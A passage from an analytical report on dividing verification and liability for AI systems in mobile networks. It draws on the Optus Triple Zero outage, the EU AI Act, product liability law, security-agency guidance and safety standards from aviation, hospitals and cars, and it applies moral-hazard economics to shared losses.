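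Phones should switch to a rival network when their own is unavailable, but the review could not fully explain why so few did. Optus had cut the time a phone spends trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, because the regulator was concerned that some Google phones could not retry after a failed call. Other Australian operators used between 150 and 600 seconds, and Optus has since returned to 600. In laboratory tests, Apple and Samsung phones behaved differently when a call failed, and some wasted time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed. The failure to switch therefore involved phone makers, Optus's timer and the industry's decision to close 3G. Schott called for an urgent, coordinated investigation.

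### How blame was divided

The review traced the blocked calls to particular decisions but didn't always find out why people had made them. According to the review, Nokia's reasons for choosing the 2022 procedure are unclear. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on an engineering blog, criticises Schott for blaming carelessness without asking how the work was normally done. It points out that the engineer who locked the gateway correctly followed a procedure that three colleagues had approved. The post goes too far when it argues that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow process, since missing planning meetings and misjudging the risk of a change look like such failures. But its main criticism is fair, because adding a fourth reviewer may not help if nobody knows why three missed the same omission.

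Counting mistakes is also a poor way to divide blame between the companies. The calls would probably have got through if Optus had not asked for the lock, if Nokia had chosen a procedure with a diversion, or if any one of the three reviewers had noticed the missing step. If each of these five acts and omissions gets an equal Shapley share, Nokia bears 80 per cent of the blame because four of them were its own, but if the two companies are treated as the parties, each bears half. Under the first method, a fourth reviewer who missed the step would raise Nokia's share to 83 per cent, so adding a check could make a company look more at fault.

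Optus accepted responsibility as a company but also pointed to individual failures. Its chief executive, Stephen Rue, declined to blame the contractor and said Optus was accountable for its network, according to iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*. But in its submission to a Senate inquiry, Optus said Nokia staff had selected and reviewed an "outdated" procedure, and some of its own core engineers had missed a planning meeting. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* reports that Optus also sped up its plan to take the work back from Nokia and began hiring 150 people to overhaul its procedures. In December, its chairman announced financial penalties for staff the company held accountable, and dismissal "in appropriate cases".

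Bringing the work in-house removes one boundary between companies, but the boundaries with phone makers and other operators remain. The following May, Optus (2026) reported measures that address the missed checks more directly: more automated test calls, a team that monitors Triple Zero around the clock, and a direct way for call-centre staff to alert that team.

On 30 July 2026 the telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), sued Optus Mobile in the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus Mobile committed 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total. Optus (2026) responded that it was reviewing the claims. These duties apply to Optus Mobile as the supplier of the phone service, so the regulator doesn't have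 to establish how responsibility for the ten mistakes divides between Optus and Nokia.

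## What do current rules require of developers, vendors and operators?

The EU's 2018 telecommunications code contains a duty similar to the one at issue in the Optus Mobile case. It requires companies that provide voice calls to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable. Such rules set the result an operator must achieve and let the operator choose the checks. Newer laws and guidelines on AI describe the checks in more detail, but most cover one AI system or product at a time, and the strictest exclude most of the AI in a mobile network.

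### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. These terms are easy to misread in telecommunications, where people often call a mobile operator a "service provider". Under the Act, an operator is a deployer when it runs another company's AI, and also a provider if it builds its own.

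The heaviest duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, test it against metrics chosen beforehand, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the formal assessment itself, without an outside body. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

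If the handover program for the moving train were high-risk under the Act, its developer would have to show that it works as intended, and the operator would have to run it as the developer intended. The developer would also have to describe how the program interacts with other hardware and software, and make it as resilient as possible to faults that arise from those interactions. Where relevant, the developer's monitoring after sale would have to include interactions with other AI systems.

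These duties could lead the developer to discover that an energy saver was switching off the cells its program relied on. But the developer would be studying the energy saver from outside. The Act doesn't require the energy saver's developer to take part in a joint test, or the operator to arrange one.

### How a company becomes the provider

A company can take on the provider's duties without having developed anything. Article 25 of the Act lists three ways this can happen (current text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The examples on the right are invented.

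| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market | A vendor sells a developer's program as part of its own product range |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An operator retrains a program in a way its developer never assessed |
| Changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk | An operator buys a program for predicting temperatures and uses it to control a data centre's fire alarms |

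In the first case, the companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently. In the second, the modification counts as substantial only if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Retraining that the provider planned and assessed in advance would therefore leave the roles unchanged, much as a change plan does for a medical device.

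The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes handing over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing.

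An AI developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator that makes that change anyway would have to carry out the provider's checks without a right under Article 25 to the documents or access it needs. This would not meet the York researchers' condition that an actor should have the means to carry out its task, although the operator would have caused the problem itself.

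### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. For the handover program, the supplier could be the cloud company whose server runs the model. A good agreement would record how much of the processor the model gets and how the developer can check this. The Act requires the agreement to cover the help the provider needs to meet its obligations, but not in that much detail.

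Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. The July amendments also allow fines for breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to make written agreements. For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, it is the lower of the two.

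*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the result as a distributed but coordinated system, in which obligations pass along the supply chain through required information sharing. This fits a single supply chain, but the energy saver and the load balancer that kept switching a cell off and on belong to two separate ones. Even if both programs were high-risk, each developer would need agreements with its own suppliers but not with the other developer. The limits of 95 and 80 per cent could appear in two complete sets of documents that nobody compared. The operator is the only company likely to receive information from both developers, but as a deployer it has no duty to test the programs together.

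### Which network AI is high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines digital infrastructure using a list in another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and that list includes public communications networks, cloud services and data centres. A mobile network can therefore qualify, but it is much less certain that its AI is a safety component.

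The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give its interpretation with practical examples. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises three conditions that must all hold. The AI must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation deploying it must be a "critical entity", meaning its government has designated it under the Directive.

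Under the last condition, the same program can be high-risk at one operator and not at another. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators need not tell AI suppliers about their designation, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. If an operator does neither, the developer may not know that it has a provider's duties.

Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission's example for digital infrastructure is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The AI Act Service Desk gives programs for managing trouble tickets, optimising the network or predicting its load as examples that are not high-risk. AI used solely for cybersecurity is also excluded.

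The law may cover more than these examples. As amended in July, it classes a component as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test based on the consequences of failure can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

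The energy saver is designed to optimise electricity use, but if it shut down every cell in a valley, people there could not call an ambulance. The Commission's examples suggest that a court or regulator would ask how directly the failure causes harm. A program that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid is not high-risk, even though a bad forecast could affect the power supply, because the link to harm is indirect. For AI that controls traffic at junctions, however, the Commission counts obstructed ambulances among the direct risks of a malfunction.

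Applied to network AI at an operator that is a critical entity, the rules would probably work like this:

| Program | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts trouble tickets | Not high-risk | The Commission gives it as an example |
| Predicts network load | Not high-risk | The Commission gives it as an example |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud centre | High-risk | The Commission gives it as an example |
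| Puts cells to sleep | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute | It optimises the network, but a failure could block emergency calls |
| Restores emergency coverage after a site fails | Unclear | It protects people, but the draft stresses physical infrastructure |

The guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) predicts that authorities will use them as a starting point, so a company that departs from them will need written reasons. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It wrote the draft before the July amendments became law, so the final version may treat programs that can affect emergency calls differently from the draft.

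The amendments also narrowed another way radio equipment could fall under the high-risk rules. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. Phones and base stations are regulated products in the EU, but an outside assessment no longer counts if it is required solely because of radio spectrum or interference and the interference doesn't affect health and safety.

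### When the duties start

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on a further extension.

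A system already in service when the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model are exempt too, even if the provider sells them after that date. An operator could therefore install a program in November 2027 and keep adding copies for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments don't settle whether a new set of learned parameters is a significant design change, which matters a lot for AI that its developer retrains every month.

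### Who pays when a defective product hurts someone

The AI Act sets duties before and during use but doesn't cover compensation for victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers it for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older products. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

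The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, along with the maker of a component that caused the defect if the manufacturer consented to including that component. Components include digital services without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A component maker is not liable if the defect resulted from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. An AI developer might use this defence if it had stated that its model needed half a processor and the vendor designed a product that supplied only a third.

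Updates extend a manufacturer's liability beyond the day of sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within its control. A court must also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A court could therefore hold it against a developer that it never considered which programs would run alongside its own, although the Directive doesn't require testing them together.

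**Joint liability** means that an injured person does not have to divide the blame between companies. Suppose a home alarm is meant to call for help when an elderly person falls, but its AI, supplied by another company, misses a fall. If both companies are liable for €100,000 in damages, the injured person can recover the full amount from either. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A manufacturer may agree by contract to give up that claim against a very small or small software company.

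The Directive also helps claimants who can't examine how a product works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer may therefore need good logs to rebut a presumption.

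However, the Directive offers little help with most network failures. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A shop that can't take card payments for a day and an operator that has to refund its customers can't claim under the Directive, so they have to rely on their contracts or other national law.

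Internet access is also outside the Directive, because the EU's legislators thought it unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable for failures of a service they don't control. But a product that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may itself be defective. If a network outage disconnected the fall alarm, its maker could be liable for not giving a warning that the connection had failed. The mobile operator, as the supplier of a service, would not be liable under this law.

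### Advice to operators from nine security agencies

The United States has no general federal law that divides AI duties the way the EU's does. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, since developers know most about the model and deployers control the setting in which it operates. It recommended that developers explain intended uses to deployers and that deployers report actual effects back to developers. It left others to work out exactly how to divide responsibility.

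The most specific official advice so far comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, for example at a dam or a water-treatment plant. The power and cooling systems of a mobile network clearly fit this definition. It is debatable whether a program that hands over calls between cells does, but most of the advice would still apply.

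The agencies tell owners and operators of infrastructure to verify that an AI system was designed securely and to understand their own responsibilities throughout the system's life. Operators should define those responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier, and any integrator or company that manages the system for them. The agencies compare this to cloud computing, where the customer and the cloud provider secure different parts of the same service. They want clear roles partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

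Several recommendations could go straight into a contract for network AI:

- The vendor discloses which of its products contain AI, how they use it, and where any outside model runs.
- The vendor tells the operator if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The operator decides whether the vendor may train AI on its operating data.
- The operator can disable AI features under agreed conditions.

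The agencies advise operators to test AI first on equipment built for tests, then on more realistic systems that include actual hardware, and only then to move it into live operation. They also suggest asking vendors whether their tests covered the software and protocol versions the product depends on. They say operators should set thresholds for returning to control without AI, and limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. The agencies are particularly cautious about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

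This advice comes closer than the AI Act to asking one company to test the assembled system. But it is voluntary, and it leaves the hardest part, deciding who does what, for operators to negotiate. It proposes no standard division of the tests. A national operator can probably get a small AI developer to accept these terms. It may have much less success with a large cloud company, whose other customers' work could slow down the operator's AI. The agencies also acknowledge that existing international standards for AI mostly concern ordinary information technology.

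### An unfinished American profile and Japan's three roles

NIST has begun to write guidance on the same subject. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, and a "profile" adapts it to a particular use. On 7 April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure. The profile will recommend risk-management practices to operators and help them pass on their requirements to developers and other companies in the supply chain. The plans include shared definitions, which the field needs, and support for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

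One planned example is an AI-powered digital twin that keeps data centres running in an emergency without overloading fragile utilities. This is similar to NICT's case, in which a power shortage leads a cloud company to move work onto an overloaded edge node. But the concept note only sets out aims and invites contributions. It does not require anyone to test such a combination.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, are not binding. They divide companies into AI developers, AI providers and business users. The developer builds the model and the AI system. The provider puts the system into a product or service, and its role includes verifying the system and connecting it to other systems. The business user is expected to operate the system properly and within the uses the provider intended.

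The word "provider" therefore means different things in Japan and the EU. In the EU, a developer that sells its handover program under its own name is the provider. Under the Japanese guidelines, that company is the developer, and the provider is a vendor that builds the program into its platform and offers it to operators. A contract that covers both places needs to define the word. The Japanese guidelines come closer to assigning responsibility for integration, because they explicitly make connecting the AI to other systems part of the provider's role. But when two vendors' programs run on one network, there are two providers, and the guidelines don't settle which should test the combination. NICT's proposed platform, also Japanese, addresses that gap.

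### Air traffic equipment

Older industries, such as air traffic control, faced similar problems before machine learning became common. Air navigation service providers run control centres that use radios, surveillance equipment and software from several manufacturers. Under European rules from 2004, manufacturers declared that their individual parts met the requirements. The service provider then verified the assembled system, signed a declaration and sent it with a technical file to the national authority. Each provider had to do this work, even when several bought the same product.

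Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 moved much of it towards the manufacturer. The treatment of each type of equipment depends on its function:

| Equipment | Who shows that it complies |
|---|---|
| Supports talks between controllers and pilots, or helps controllers keep aircraft apart | The manufacturer applies to the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, which certifies the equipment |
| Sends or receives signals for communication, navigation or surveillance | A design organisation that EASA has approved declares compliance |
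| Other equipment covered by the rules | The service provider issues a statement of compliance, or an approved design organisation does so |

A manufacturer can therefore prove once that a product complies, and several service providers can rely on the result. Each provider still has to integrate the equipment and assess the safety of changes to what European rules call the functional system, meaning the equipment, procedures and people together. A certified display could still be unsafe if control room staff have learned a different alarm colour, and the provider has to find that out.

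Another European regulation, (EU) 2017/373, imposes a duty that the AI Act does not. A service provider whose planned change affects other providers must work out with them how they depend on one another. They must also agree on any assumptions and safety measures that involve more than one of them, and use only the agreed versions in their assessments. If such a rule had applied to the overloaded edge node, the operator and the cloud company would have had to agree on how much work each could send there.

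Little evidence exists yet on how well the 2023 division works, because it is new and its transitional arrangements cover equipment already in service. Air traffic control is also a favourable case, since its service providers already answer to safety regulators and their systems change slowly. AI will test the arrangement, and EU law requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

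### Hospital networks

Hospitals resemble mobile operators more closely because they buy equipment from many companies and keep adding to it. An infusion pump may send alarms over the same network as office email. The pump's manufacturer has tested the pump and another company has tested the network switch, but a new setting on the switch could still delay an alarm.

The international standard IEC 80001-1, first published in 2010, gives responsibility for the risks of the combined network to the hospital, which it calls the responsible organisation. Under the original edition, the hospital appoints a risk manager for the network and assesses changes before they go live. The aim is to protect safety, effectiveness, and the security of data and systems. Device manufacturers explain what their products need from the network and what could go wrong, and suppliers of other information technology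 document their products.

When a project involves several companies, the hospital can record who does what in a **responsibility agreement**. For the pump, the manufacturer might state the longest acceptable delay for an alarm, the network supplier might measure delays on a busy switch, and the hospital might test a real alarm on the ward. The agreement would also record who has to report later changes. Unlike the AI Act's written agreements, a single responsibility agreement can cover all the companies in a project, including those that don't supply each other.

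The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and there is little public evidence about its effects. A 2014 technical report added guidance on writing responsibility agreements, and a second edition of the standard followed in 2021. These publications show that specialists kept working on the method, but not that hospitals used it widely or had fewer failures as a result. The approach also depends on hospital staff who understand both medical devices and networks. A small hospital may have no staff who understand either, and it has little power to make a large manufacturer disclose more.

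### Cars

Carmakers buy brakes, sensors and software from suppliers, which often develop them for a specific car. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers the safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems. It requires a carmaker and a supplier that share development work to have a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager at each company and lists the activities each company will carry out, the information and documents they will exchange, and who is responsible for each. Suppliers need the same kind of agreement with their own suppliers.

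For an electronic brake, the carmaker might require that a fault not lock a wheel. The supplier would design the brake's controller, analyse how it could fail and test it. The agreement would entitle the carmaker to see specified results, and the supplier could keep the rest of its design confidential. The carmaker normally remains responsible for testing the complete vehicle, because no other company has it.

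ISO 26262 also allows a supplier to develop a part before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the company that installs the part has to check that they hold. This is the same principle as an assume-guarantee contract, and a network vendor could use it for a program it sells to many operators.

The scheme has worked in the sense that carmakers commonly require these agreements from their suppliers. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because the agreements are confidential and cars have changed in many other ways since 2011. The standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, but a neural network can misjudge a scene with no fault in its hardware or code. The industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards.

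US federal rules make carmakers responsible for safety defects in a vehicle and its original equipment, whoever made the part, so they have a further reason to check the whole car. A mobile network has no equivalent of the finished car, because the operator keeps adding programs and equipment for as long as the network runs.

### The duties compared

All three older schemes require one organisation to examine the assembled system. The rules written specifically for AI either assign that task to no one or only advise the operator to do it.

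| Rule | Force | Party and checking duty | Who checks the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU telecommunications code | Law | The operator must keep emergency services reachable, by whatever checks it chooses | The operator, for that result only |
| EU AI Act | Law; duties for high-risk infrastructure AI start in December 2027 | The provider assesses its own system, suppliers assist it, and the deployer follows instructions and monitors | **Nobody** |
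| EU Product Liability Directive | Law for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No duty to check; makers of products and components pay for certain harm from defects | **Nobody** |
| CISA and allied agencies' guidance | Voluntary | The operator agrees roles with its suppliers and tests AI before live use | The operator, as advice only |
| NIST profile | Voluntary; at the concept stage in April 2026 | None assigned in the concept note | **Nobody so far** |
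| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Voluntary | The developer builds the AI, the provider verifies and connects it, and the user operates it as intended | **Nobody**, if several providers share a network |
| EU air traffic rules | Law | EASA, the manufacturer or the service provider shows that equipment complies; the service provider assesses changes | The service provider |
| IEC 80001-1 | Voluntary standard | Manufacturers and suppliers give information; the hospital assesses the network's risks | The hospital |
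| ISO 26262 | Standard, often required by contract | Each supplier checks its part as agreed; the carmaker tests the vehicle | The carmaker |

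## How should verification work be divided?

Since the AI rules don't require anyone to test the assembled network, the companies have to divide the checking themselves, usually by contract. Lawyers, economists and engineers have proposed several principles for doing so. Three failures from earlier examples help to compare them:

- **The switching loop.** One developer's energy saver keeps shutting a cell down and another developer's load balancer keeps waking it, but only when the two cells' combined load is between 80 and 95 per cent.
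- **The overloaded edge node.** An operator's AI and a cloud company's AI add work to the same site at the same time.
- **The slow answer.** Another customer's video-analysis job takes processing power from the handover model, and phones on a moving train change cells too late.

### Knowledge, control and cost

One approach is to assign each check to the company that knows the part best. The AI developer knows where its model becomes less accurate, and the vendor knows how quickly a base station carries out an instruction. This works well for faults inside a single part, but less well for faults between parts. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a developer knows its model's limitations but not how customers will use it, and that customers may never learn about those limitations. Some risks arise only when a limitation and a use combine,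 so nobody knows about them beforehand. In the switching loop, each developer knows one threshold and has no reason to ask for the other.

Another approach is for the company that controls a part to check it, since that company can act on the result. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and control. The cloud company has both in the slow-answer case. The operator controls which programs run on its network, so it could stop the switching loop, but it may not know either threshold.

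The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimise the combined costs of accidents and their prevention, the spreading of losses, and administration. He favoured strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless, partly because it is simpler to administer.

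The company that can find a fault most cheaply may not be the one that can fix it most cheaply. In the switching loop, the operator could find the conflict by comparing the two thresholds, but one of the developers would have to fix it. If the programs were neural networks, finding the conflict would require testing them together, and a laboratory might do that most cheaply. The companies may not know which of them is the cheapest avoider until after a failure.

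Scholars also disagree about who is usually the cheapest avoider of AI harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus, with many caveats, that it is the AI developer rather than the user or operator. But that paper is about developers of the most advanced models, and a network operator can prevent many failures cheaply by limiting where a program may run. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests also considering who has the resources to remedy the harm. A ten-person developer, for example, might be the cheapest avoider of a regional outage but unable to pay for the damage.

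### Making the operator answer for everything

A simpler solution is to make the operator responsible for the whole network. Customers and regulators then know whom to approach, and the operator can refuse to install a program that nobody has checked. Hospitals have a similar role under the standard for medical networks.

The big equipment vendors agree that operators should be in control. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Oguz Sunay of Nokia says the operator's policy "must govern the outcome". Akhil Gokul of Ericsson says operators should keep authority over an agent's permissions and over changes to the live network, wherever the model runs. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung says operators should own the loop in which an agent reasons, acts and observes the result, though they don't need to own every component.

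Nokia and Ericsson were less definite about who is liable when an AI's change causes an outage. They said it would depend on the design of the deployment, the contracts, the authority given to the agent, the law and the facts. This position suits vendors, because a company that is formally in control is likely to be blamed first. Operators have said less about how to divide verification work. AT&T, for example, holds that complex problems still need people, but that doesn't settle who should check a supplier's model.

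Formal control may also give an operator little influence. Sunay warns that whoever supplies the models, policies and stored context behind an agent's decisions could influence the network more than the company that hosts it. An operator could then have the final say over decisions it can't examine. Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on one party because that party becomes liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

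British financial regulation offers a partial remedy. When banks outsource important work, they must ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect that work, cooperates with the regulator, and allows access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these duties led suppliers to offer special terms to financial customers. A similar rule for network operators would help an operator that wanted a cloud company's load records, because all its competitors would have to ask for them too.

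The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if the supplier's failure could threaten financial stability. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in scenario tests and incident exercises. A similar rule in telecommunications could require the cloud company to take part in a test of the edge node. However, Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine what they learn from all the companies.

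### Testing before assigning responsibility

Decisions in an AI-native network may pass between AI, fixed rules and people, so NICT would not assign responsibility to a fixed party in advance. NICT considers it more important to verify "what happens under which conditions". The companies could then use the results to write their service agreements and set the boundaries of responsibility.

This suits the edge node. If a joint test showed that a node with a capacity of 100 already carries 80 at busy times, the companies could agree that the cloud company may add at most 20. Before the test, they could only guess what the limit should be and who should keep to it.

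But somebody has to arrange the test, and companies that expect to argue about responsibility later have little reason to volunteer. A reasonable compromise would be to provisionally assign each check to a party now and revise the assignments after the first joint tests. Responsibility for outcomes can be decided later, once the tests have produced evidence.

| Principle | Switching loop | Overloaded edge node | Slow answer |
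|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever knows the part | Each developer knows one threshold, and nobody compares them | The operator and the cloud company each know half | The developer knows what the model needs, and the cloud company knows what it gets |
| Whoever controls the part | The operator chooses the programs, and each developer sets its own threshold | Each company controls the load it adds | The cloud company |
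| Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply | The operator finds the conflict, and either developer fixes it | Probably the cloud company, by limiting what it moves | The cloud company, by reserving capacity |
| The operator answers for everything | The operator, which needs both thresholds or a joint test | The operator, which can't see the cloud company's plans | The operator, which relies on the cloud company's records |
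| Test first, then assign | Works if the test covers the critical range of loads | Works if the cloud company takes part | Works if the test includes other customers' jobs |

The first three principles largely agree about the slow answer, because the cloud company knows about the shortage, controls it and can prevent it cheaply. They are less clear about the switching loop and the edge node, where the fault lies between companies.

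### Why companies that share a loss may not check

Even a sensible division of the work can fail if checking costs a company more than it saves that company. Bengt Holmstrom (1982) analysed this problem for teams in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. As Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, only the team's total output is observable, so each member's pay can depend only on that total, and the shares have to add up to it. The same problem arises when companies share a loss.

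Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer, an equipment vendor and an operator expect a joint loss of 30 if nobody checks anything. Each can spend 4 on a check that cuts that loss by 9. If all three check, they spend 12 and the expected loss falls to 3, so the total cost is 15 instead of 30.

If they share losses equally, however, each company saves only 3 by making a check that costs 4, so skipping the check is cheaper whatever the others do. Nobody checks, and each company expects to lose 10. If all three checked, each would have an expected cost of only 5.

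Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. A company gains from checking only if

its share of the loss × 9 > 4

so its share must be more than 44 per cent. Three such shares would add up to more than 133 per cent, which means that no division of the loss can persuade all three to check. Leaving the matter to negotiation after a failure doesn't help either. If each company thinks it has a one-in-three chance of paying for everything, its check still saves it an expected 3.

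Other arrangements change the result, but they require somebody to observe different things:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Expected loss | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Nobody | 30 | The size of the loss |
| Each company pays the full loss | All three | 3 | The size of the loss |
| Only the operator pays | The operator | 21 | The size of the loss |
| Only companies that skipped a check pay | All three | 3 | After a failure, which companies had skipped a check |
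| Contracts require checks and penalise skipping them | All three, if the penalties are high enough | 3 | Whether each company has made its check properly |

**Full liability for each company** makes each check worth 9 to the company that pays for it. But together the companies pay three times the loss, so the extra money has to go to someone else. Holmstrom has a "principal" run such a scheme, for whom payments and losses don't have to balance. A regulator that imposes fines could play this role. The operator could not, because it would profit from outages if it kept the extra money.

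This arrangement is harsh because a careful company would pay in full for a failure it could not have prevented. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk. Ordinary joint liability does not have the same effect as making each company fully liable, because the companies' final shares still add up to 100 per cent.

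**Liability for the operator alone** gives only the operator a reason to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss is likely to invest too little in preventing it. The operator could pay the other two parties to check. Any price between 4 and 9 would benefit both sides, as long as the operator could tell whether the check was done properly.

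**Liability for companies that skipped a check** works even though the shares add up to 100 per cent, because a company can avoid paying by checking. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law has a related rule for some discrimination cases, dividing responsibility between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Liability for skipped checks doesn't settle who pays the remaining loss of 3 when everyone has checked. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) treats the division of such losses as another way to influence how parties behave.

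**Contractual duties** can be enforced before a failure occurs. To deter a company from skipping its check, the penalty times the chance of getting caught must exceed the 4 that the company saves. If the operator inspects half the checks, the penalty must be more than 8. Checks leave records, which makes them easier to observe than most teamwork, but a report marked "passed" may cover only the easy cases, so the operator would need the raw results and the right to repeat some of the tests.

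The example assumes that each check is useful on its own. If the loss fell by 27 only when all three companies checked, each would save 9 under equal shares, and checking would be worthwhile if the others did it too. But a company that expected another to skip its check would skip its own. The companies could solve this problem by showing each other evidence of their checks, without changing who pays.

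The company at the start of the chain may invest too little in safety, according to a more detailed model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). The model has a language-model provider that first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates fees with competing firms, which add safety training of their own. The provider may underinvest because its fees don't reflect the full benefit to its customers. Competition makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. In the model, minimum safety rules raise investment, although strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. The model doesn't cover clashes between different suppliers' programs, which are the main difficulty in a network.

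AI agents may face similar choices when they check each other's work. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an agent can keep its own reward or give up reward to uncover a hazard and warn another agent. Two frontier models, Muse and Opus, completed the whole sequence almost every time. Open-weight models often failed because the second agent did not use the information. Paying for warnings is therefore not enough unless someone is responsible for acting on them.

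### When the whole is somebody else's module

Companies can also neglect the whole system without calculating the cost. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found many acknowledged possible harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job. One engineer built translation demonstrations from existing components. He knew the translations could be biased, but he expected whoever deployed the service to deal with it, and he didn't take full responsibility for the components either. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company was relieved that program managers stood between him and the users.

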